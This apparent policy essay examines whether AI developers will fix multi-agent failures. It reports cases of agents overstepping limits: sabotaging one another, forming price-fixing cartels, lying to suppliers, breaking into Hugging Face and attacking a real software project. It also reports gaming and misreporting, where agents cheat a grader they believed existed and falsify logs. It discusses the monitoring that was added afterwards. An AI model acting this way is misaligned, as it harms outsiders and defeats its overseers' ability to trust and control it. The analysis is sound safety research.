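The companies that build AI agents have a commercial reason to fix many multi-agent failures before any government tells them to. A customer who sets three agents to work on the same software will look for another product if they delete one another's work. Companies also hold the logs and can change an agent without waiting for a legislature. A firm that runs all the agents involved can detect, trace and fix a failure by itself.

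The evidence from 2026 partly supports this argument. Companies made real progress on failures that made their agents less useful, but less on failures that earn money for an agent's owner at somebody else's expense.

### Why rival developers want compatible agents

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, sell agents that negotiate with each other. Each developer can train its agents to split gains equally or in proportion to what each side invested. Alder's customers do better with equal shares and Birch's with proportional shares. But if the agents follow different rules, they deadlock and neither company earns anything. The table gives the profits in millions of dollars, with Alder's first.

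| | Birch chooses equal shares | Birch chooses proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alder chooses equal shares | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Alder chooses proportional shares | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk uses a game-theory model to ask whether AI developers will coordinate. In the model, once two companies have settled on a rule, neither gains by abandoning it. An agreement between them would therefore need little outside enforcement, unlike an agreement to cut pollution, where each party can gain by cheating.

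Reaching the agreement is harder. If each company has to choose before it sees the other's choice, it can only guess. Game theorists model this uncertainty with a mixed equilibrium, in which each company's choice is just unpredictable enough to make the other indifferent between its two options. If Birch chooses equal shares with probability q, Alder is indifferent when

3q = 2(1 − q), so q = 2/5

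By the same reasoning, Alder chooses equal shares with probability 3/5. The chance that they match is (3/5 × 2/5) + (2/5 × 3/5) = 48%, so they mismatch 52% of the time. Each company expects to earn 1.2 million (3 × 2/5), which is less than the 2 million it would get under the other's preferred rule. If they could talk first and agree to toss a coin, each would expect 2.5 million.

A clear first mover solves the problem. If Alder releases its agents a year early and cannot easily change them, Birch gets 2 million by adopting equal shares and nothing otherwise, so it adopts them. In a close race, both companies may commit before either knows what the other has done.

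Frequent new releases give the companies chances to repair a mismatch, but also a reason to hold out. Over ten releases, Birch would earn 20 million by accepting equal shares every time. If it insisted on proportional shares and Alder gave in after three releases, Birch would earn 3 million from each of the remaining seven, or 21 million in total. Both companies would earn nothing for as long as neither gave in.

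Developers might even fix the problem without understanding it. Torges imagines two laboratories whose early systems interact badly, with each laboratory adjusting its own system until the trouble stops. He thinks the chance of this depends a lot on how fast and how smoothly AI develops. A third firm might also sell a bargaining module so good that every developer adopts it.

### Newer models settle more of their conflicts

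Anthropic tested a version of the customer's problem after noticing similar behaviour in real use. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite a Python program, each in a different language, without telling any copy about the other two. It did 120 four-hour runs per model.

All the models quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, when all but one gave up, or when the agents agreed on a truce, while other runs never settled.

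Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models ended by force or did not end at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces across the models, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in.

This large improvement is what one would expect if companies fix failures that annoy their customers. But some of the truces came only after a Mythos agent had locked the others out. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages, and in one, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents conceded gracefully, which meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

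Anthropic also asked teams of agents to build a computer game. In a team of 80, the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, mainly by working in separate files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes.

A third experiment concerned coordinated pricing, a failure that an agent's owner might welcome. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, gave them identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

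Anthropic concludes that the failures in its experiments need not be permanent, but that "nothing suggests they will fix themselves, either", meaning that more intelligent or better-behaved individual agents will not automatically coordinate well. Developers could deliberately do the work needed to fix the failures, and Anthropic hopes they will do it early. In these experiments, developers would have a commercial reason to start with the sabotage, but no similar reason to stop the price-fixing.

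### A correction that did not last

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several agents compete at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena version. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 and two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, used tactics such as lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

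Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 explains that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the deception had stopped but the price-fixing continued at a lower rate, so the Cooperative AI Foundation was too generous in writing that the bad behaviour had disappeared.

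The new model was also worse at business. At the highest reasoning effort, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to the model being easier to scam and worse at bargaining.

Long reasoning, rather than honesty, may explain some of the gap. With less reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 earned $5,787, compared with Opus 4.7's $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that very long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it lost track of earlier events.

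Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial reversal. Anthropic's Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

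The problem affects models from more than one developer. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Opus 5 won the contest with an average balance of $11,182.

Agents can compete without cheating, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude and finished ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena. The models often recognised that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently with real customers. Even so, after Anthropic had identified a cause and acted on it, similar behaviour returned in its next tested model within two weeks. A developer that wants to sell agents as shrewd negotiators will be tempted to accept some of this behaviour, especially if the people it harms are not its customers.

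### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI had a stronger incentive to act after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during security tests in July 2026, because the failure was public and had compromised its own research systems. It described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, thirty days after the alert that led it to discover the intrusion. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

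OpenAI also moved risky work into more isolated computing environments with less internet access. It now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in this kind of training or in tests. The monitors examine the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor.

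Under another new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company had good reason to want this rule. It reports that staff who investigated an alert on 27 June found agents using an internal service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

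OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitoring may do less well with a failure that looks different.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages came from training. It had rewarded some agents for working together on shared tasks, and the habit seems to have spread to agents that should have worked alone. It is now building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that reward them for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

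Other companies are likely to face the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that multi-agent systems would become nearly universal and would rely on more than clever prompts. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that each way of training such agents carries its own risk. Agents that learn to cooperate may abandon their own task too readily for the group's, while agents that learn to compete may exploit others. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions may exaggerate what they did or hide their work from the rest. Adding another model to penalise bad behaviour does not remove the incentive, and may teach the agents to hide it better.

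Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power for the investigation alone. OpenAI also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour. This is good evidence that a company will pay to correct a serious failure once it is public.

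OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence that the company will keep accepting delays for safety. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guarantees that OpenAI or Anthropic will give themselves enough time before moving on. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

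OpenAI also had an unusual amount of control. It owned the agents and the computers they ran on, so it could stop everything at once, which it could not have done if the agents had belonged to five companies.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

A company that considers only its own profit will fix a failure if the failure costs it more than the remedy. Suppose a failure would cost the company $5 million in refunds and lost sales and cost other people $20 million, while preventing it would cost the company $8 million. Prevention would save society $17 million overall but leave the company $3 million worse off. If the people harmed could recover half their losses from the company, the failure would cost it $15 million, and prevention would be worth the $8 million.

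Outside costs also change the game between Alder and Birch. Earlier, a deadlock left both companies with nothing. Suppose instead that each still earns 2.5 million in a deadlock, because outsiders bear most of the damage.

| | Birch chooses equal shares | Birch chooses proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alder chooses equal shares | 3, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Alder chooses proportional shares | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 3 |

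Alder now earns more with equal shares whatever Birch does (3 million instead of 2.5, or 2.5 instead of 2). Birch likewise always earns more with proportional shares. They therefore mismatch every time, and a clear first mover no longer helps, because the other company has no reason to follow. This happens whenever a mismatch is worth more than 2 million to each company. The commercial case for compatible agents therefore depends on the developers, or customers who can leave them, bearing most of the cost of a conflict.

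In the July incident, the outsider, Hugging Face, was easy to identify and could complain. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences against cyberattacks. He also asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study. The $100 million request was several times the estimated computing cost of OpenAI's investigation, though it was not a measure of the damage.

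Most outsiders have less influence. If two shops' agents keep the price of a drink 20 cents too high, no single buyer loses enough to investigate, and the shops profit. The company that sold the agents may hear no complaints, because its customers are the shops, and they are satisfied.

### What buyers can find out

Commercial pressure also depends on buyers knowing which agents cause trouble. The Cooperative AI Foundation found that companies' system cards contain hardly any tests of how agents behave with one another.

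Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 runs to more than 240 pages and reports results for teams of agents in its chapter on capabilities. In its main alignment audit, another model conducted about 2,600 investigations of Opus 4.8, looking for bad behaviour. The audit was substantial, but a buyer would learn more from it about how Opus 4.8 treats its users than about how it would treat another company's purchasing agent. The Vending-Bench results, which an outside firm produced, come closer to measuring the latter.

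Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for publishing embarrassing findings that competitors can learn from. Anthropic released its experiments on sabotage and collusion without waiting for a public scandal. But rivals that stay silent gain an advantage over a company that publishes such results, because buyers could wrongly assume that the rivals' products are safer.

### Agreements between competitors

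Some failures need a joint remedy. Alder and Birch would each expect more than twice as much from a coin toss as from guessing, but they would have to talk to each other first. Torges suggests that existing standards bodies, such as the IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization, could host such negotiations. He is unsure whether developers would agree on compatible features or build one joint system. The cost of combining organisations is a weak reason to prefer compatible features, though it becomes stronger as more companies are involved. But a small number of private developers who understood the stakes would have strong reasons to build a joint system.

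Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may limit what AI companies can agree on. Torges notes that it applies to self-regulation as well as mergers and could be decisive for commercial developers. He leaves open how much coordination it would allow.

The difficulty probably depends on what the companies want to agree on. A shared test of whether agents sabotage one another's files has little to do with prices, but a shared rule for how agents divide the gains from a sale is much closer to a price agreement, particularly if the developers also use the agents to sell their own services. Bargaining failures are therefore among the hardest for companies to correct on their own, because the most direct remedy is an agreement that their lawyers may advise them not to discuss.

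## Whether failures give a warning in time

OpenAI tightened its monitoring only after its agents broke into Hugging Face. About six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. This was early enough to prevent the attack, but OpenAI did not treat what the team had seen as a warning.

### Who knew what before the attack

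The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. The first messages came from earlier training runs, in which a missing file made some agents' tasks impossible to complete. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

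| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Other agents, from the next day |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team that sees an agent doing this and using the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
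| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | Security staff, though the leaders of the response do not know about the message board |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up a new message board within a day or so | Only the agents, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which has locked them out by 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
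| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | OpenAI does not yet suspect its own agents |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

No one at OpenAI saw the messages for two weeks, and the company took almost eight more weeks to learn what its agents had done, so most of the delay came after the first detection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

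OpenAI erased the first message board when it rebuilt the affected service on 6 July. Two groups of staff had already come across the board, although the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that OpenAI erased it without detecting it. The staff's knowledge had not reached the people in charge of the response. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration had records of thousands of close encounters before the collision near Reagan National Airport.

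Warnings are easier to recognise afterwards. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. To judge the staff fairly, one would also need to know how many similar alerts were harmless.

Erasing the messages did not remove the agents' habit of leaving them, and agents that had trained while the old board existed started a new one. The Cooperative AI Foundation draws the broader lesson that removing groups of misbehaving agents will tend to leave the most persistent and best hidden ones. This one case can't establish that, but it shows that a company can repair the system its agents misused without removing the cause from the model.

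The early signals were valuable because the attack was fast. Agents gained administrator access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face machine. An alarm at the start of the break-in would have given OpenAI hours to respond, while the team's observation in May gave it more than six weeks.

Once both companies were looking, attributing the attack to the agents took only one day from OpenAI's alert. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Attribution would probably have taken longer if the agents had belonged to several companies, each with part of the evidence.

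### What the agents did together

OpenAI let two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those 1,200 were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part.

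The trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked.

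OpenAI was not using a grader of that kind, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company partly because they shared a mistaken belief, so the incident was a correlated failure as well as collusion.

Being in the group also changed what agents were willing to do. Some ended their own runs, giving up their chance of passing, to gather information for the others. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The group may therefore have worsened existing misbehaviour rather than corrupted agents that would otherwise have behaved well.

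No agent tried to alert a person, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. A few agents showed some restraint. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea as manipulative. This restraint rarely changed what the agents did and gave OpenAI no warning.

Chance may have limited the attack. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably shut them down. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were involved until eight days later.

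OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which left out the messages in May, and the investigation did not examine OpenAI's own response. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are more reliable than their explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

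### A second incident in the same month

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

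In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer. The agent then used a false account to try to discredit Demir. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

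Agents also cooperated in an independent test by AISI. One left public messages inviting others on the same exercise to work with it, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This was much less elaborate than the message board at OpenAI, but it involved another developer's model and another organisation's test, which makes it harder to dismiss the July attack as a peculiarity of one research model.

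Once alerted, AISI acted much faster than OpenAI, stopping every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier, and the alert came from general network security because nobody had set up monitoring of the test as it ran. Most of AISI's delay came before it detected the behaviour, whereas OpenAI spent most of its delay deciding what the early signs meant.

The Mythos 5 agent might be excused if it thought the developers were part of the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that the code-sharing site was probably real, but the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test anyway.

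In August, AISI called the evidence on this mixed. It could not yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how likely such behaviour would be outside a test. In some runs, faulty instructions had led agents to believe they could not finish the exercise without exceeding its limits, but in others an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

### Eight criteria for a useful warning

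Even a public failure can lead to no change. Some people who want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI have proposed eight criteria that a warning shot must meet to prompt an effective response. The table applies these criteria to the July attack on Hugging Face.

| Criterion | What it requires | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is likely to happen at all | Met, since it happened |
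| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent something worse | Probably met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak outside the technology industry |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to create a shared moment | Met: the public learned of the attack and its cause within a week |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Depends on whom one asks |
| Attribution | People accept that AI caused it | Met, since OpenAI took responsibility |
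| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain |
| Response available | Somebody has a workable policy ready | Partly met |

The attack on Hugging Face by agents at OpenAI alarmed security experts, but it was not very visceral because it left most people's lives unchanged. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private collections of code. By contrast, a ransomware attack in 2021 led the Colonial Pipeline company to stop pumping fuel to the south-eastern United States, and drivers queued for petrol.

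Some people expected an attack like this, and others did not. Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that agents could combine into a group more dangerous than its members, and the Cooperative AI Foundation says that all of the recent incidents were anticipated. The attack confirmed the view of people who already believed this, but it could do more to change the minds of people who had considered the danger theoretical.

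The backlash criterion reflects its proposers' aim of restraining AI development. An event that doesn't meet it could still persuade companies to monitor their agents or governments to require incident reports. Fear can also lead organisations to use more AI. OpenAI concluded in its report that organisations need to use AI more widely for defence, and Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for computing power for the same purpose.

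On the last criterion, experts had already proposed ways to report incidents and test models, and a reporting bill was pending in Congress. Less was available for dealings between different companies' agents, where neutral tests were still mostly an idea.

An event could meet all eight criteria and still draw attention to the wrong danger. After July, for example, a company might isolate its test systems perfectly but do nothing about how its purchasing agents bargain.

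### The case that July was a cheap, clear warning

Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). The paper argues that the attack made the loss of control over AI agents a real problem rather than a theoretical one while the damage was still limited, and that governments should use this lucky escape.

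The damage was small compared with what the same abilities could do in a bank or a hospital. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face recovered. Outsiders also got a detailed account of what had gone wrong, including a written record of what each participant was trying to do, which few failures in other industries provide. Within seven weeks of the break-in, both companies and the independent investigators had published reports, some of which quoted the agents' reasoning.

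However, Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. OpenAI's report also left out the messages from earlier months that its staff had shown at a security conference. Other companies would find those messages useful, because the early signs are what they most need to recognise.

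CNAS published its argument before OpenAI revealed how much its staff had seen in May and June. That disclosure suggests that the warning came earlier than CNAS knew, but it also weakens the assumption that people will respond to a warning once they have one, because OpenAI's pause and new monitoring came after the public scandal, not after the first private signs.

### The case that it was late and narrow

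Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. If the target had been a small organisation with no security team, OpenAI might have relied on its own alert of 19 July, by which time the agents had moved on to OpenAI's internal systems. Even then, people might not have connected the two incidents.

The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses for customers, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it never meant to release. In preliminary tests after the incident, agents' tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, there would have been about 7 instead of 700. Tests of single agents can't show whether those seven would have achieved little or recruited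 others.

This objection limits what people can learn from the July incident about the agents that companies sell. But the incident is still relevant to ordinary life. AISI describes testing with open internet access and safeguards switched off as common practice, so agents do run in these conditions, and Hugging Face suffered the consequences without having agreed to any test.

A stronger limitation is that the agents all belonged to one organisation and had the same goal. They had disputes over shared tools, and some pressed others to keep promises to sacrifice their own runs, but they did not represent owners with opposing interests, as negotiating agents do. The July attack was an example of collusion, so it provides little evidence about whether rival companies' agents will fail to reach agreements.

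To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose someone starts by giving each of three questions a 50% chance that the answer is yes. How far the July attack should change each estimate depends on how much more likely the attack was if the answer is yes than if it is no.

| Question | Chance of such an attack if yes | Chance if no | Belief after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents without safeguards collude readily? | 80% | 20% | 80% |
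| Do the agents that companies sell collude readily? | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Do rival companies' agents often fail to make deals? | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second belief changes only a little, because an attack under reduced safeguards was fairly likely either way, and the third does not change. The July incident does not justify becoming equally worried about all three, or ceasing to worry about bargaining because the incident involved none.

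On balance, the July attack was a real warning about collusion, and an even clearer one about how companies handle early signs. It is not a reason to wait for a similar warning about conflict, because nothing in it suggests that one would come first.

### Failures that leave no visible event

The attack became public because its victim noticed and spoke up, but other intrusions have gone unnoticed by their victims. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, beginning in April. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had detected anything.

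Anthropic found these three cases by searching about 141,000 records of old tests. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. In the tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In a further search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. These cases show that an AI company can overlook an intrusion by its own model for seven months, even with a complete record of it, although none of them was a multi-agent failure.

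According to Ryan Greenblatt, an investigator of the July attack whom CNAS cites, companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than ones that stay inside their own systems. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had been "happening for a while". The public record therefore probably overrepresents dramatic break-ins relative to the smaller failures that came before them.

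Agents can also falsify the record of what they have done. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied had falsified some entries. All the cases they found were small experiments aimed at the imaginary grader and were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Investigations that rely on agents' own logs will be less reliable if agents get better at falsifying them.

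Some failures involve no event that stands out. When sellers' programs keep prices high, every sale looks normal. A failed negotiation is even harder to recognise, because people often fail to agree and nobody records the deal the two sides could have made.

Suppose that 10% of negotiations between people fail, but 13% of those between agents do, because the agents have incompatible ideas of fairness. A buyer whose agent conducts 200 negotiations a year would see about 26 failures instead of 20. Chance alone would produce a total that high roughly one year in ten, so the buyer would have no reason to suspect its agent. Across 500 such buyers, there would be about 13,000 failures instead of 10,000, and chance would normally shift that total by only about a hundred. Anyone who could see all the records would clearly see the pattern, but few buyers want their competitors to know how often their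 negotiations fail.

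## How financial regulators responded to interacting trading programs

Companies would have to pool their records to notice a pattern of bad negotiation by their agents, but financial regulators can demand such records. They also have long experience with automated systems that react to one another. Even so, American regulators took almost five months to explain a crash in 2010 that lasted about half an hour. The trading programs followed fixed rules, which made them simpler than today's AI agents, but the crash was still a multi-agent failure because most of the programs did what they were built to do.

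### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day because investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund company was protecting itself against further falls in the shares it owned.

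Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. They reported that the fund's program was set to trade an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

The instruction to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume was reasonable only while high volume meant that many people wanted to buy. If 10,000 contracts trade each minute, such a program sells 900 a minute and needs about 83 minutes to sell all 75,000. If other traders pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700 a minute and finishes in about 28 minutes, even though nobody new wants to buy. The real program took about 20 minutes.

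The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much at any time. By 2:41 these programs had bought as much as they were designed to hold, and they began selling, competing with the fund. With few other buyers, they traded largely with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The programs behaved much as they had on the three previous days.

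The E-mini price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover.

Trading in many individual shares was still disrupted. Trading firms had set their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could check for errors. Each pause was sensible on its own, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as a cent that nobody had expected to be used. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

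The five-second pause in Chicago helped even though its designers had not predicted this sale. American share markets also had market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the crash of 1987, but none triggered because their thresholds were too high. Preparing in advance therefore worked in only one of the two markets, mostly because of where people had set the thresholds.

### Five weeks for one remedy, ten years for another

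The table measures how long each of the main remedies took to come into operation after the crash.

| Remedy | Proposed | Approved | In operation | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single shares | By June 2010 | 10 June 2010 | From 11 June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Market access rule | 13 January 2010 | November 2010 | Mostly from July 2011 | 14 months |
| Limit up–limit down | 5 April 2011 | 31 May 2012 | 8 April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
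| Consolidated audit trail | 26 May 2010 | Final plan in 2016 | Brokers report from 2020 | 10 years |

On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% or more in the previous five minutes. The rule began as a trial covering S&P 500 companies. On 10 September the SEC (2010) extended it to the larger Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded funds, which people can buy and sell like shares.

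The SEC could act this quickly because a pause works even if nobody knows the cause. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the investigators' preliminary findings came on 18 May and their full findings on 30 September, almost four months after the pauses began. The exchanges also already had the power to stop trading, so the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, only had to get their leaders to agree on one rule.

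These first pauses began after a price had jumped, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share. The exchanges replaced these pauses with limit up–limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For a large company trading at about $40, the band might run from $38 to $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

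This better remedy took much longer. Its start was planned for 4 February 2013, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers*, but slipped by another two months. The trial pauses protected many shares in the meantime, so the delay did less harm than it otherwise would have. According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), more than 90% of cases in which a price reached its limit resolved in under five seconds, and the new system reduced extreme temporary price swings compared with the old pauses.

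### The rule that came before the crash

The SEC started work on one of the remedies almost four months before the crash. On 13 January, it proposed that brokers should have to check their customers' orders automatically before the orders reached an exchange (SEC, 2010). Some brokers were letting customers trade under the broker's identity without any checks. By one estimate, such trading made up 38% of the daily volume in American shares. Schapiro compared the practice to lending a car to a friend who has no licence. Investment Executive's *SEC bans unfiltered access to markets* reports that the commissioners adopted the rule unanimously.

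Regulators acted early, but the rule probably would not have prevented the flash crash even if it had been in force. It was designed to catch orders that were mistaken or too large for the customer's credit. The fund company intended to sell its 75,000 contracts and could afford to, and the damage came from how other programs reacted.

Two years later, a failure did fit the rule. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large share-trading firm, switched on new software that its staff had installed on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained old code that kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's request. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

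The rule was in force by then, but Knight had not complied with it properly. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million after finding that it had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Like OpenAI's staff before the attack on Hugging Face, Knight's staff did not recognise the warning they had received.

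Knight's mistake began inside a single firm, so it is weak evidence about how separately owned programs interact. But it does show that regulators can choose the right rule in advance and still not prevent the failure. A rule protects a firm only if it fits the failure and the firm follows it. If a rule has a 40% chance of fitting a failure, and only 70% of firms comply, the chance that it protects any one firm is 28%.

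### When a remedy caused its own trouble

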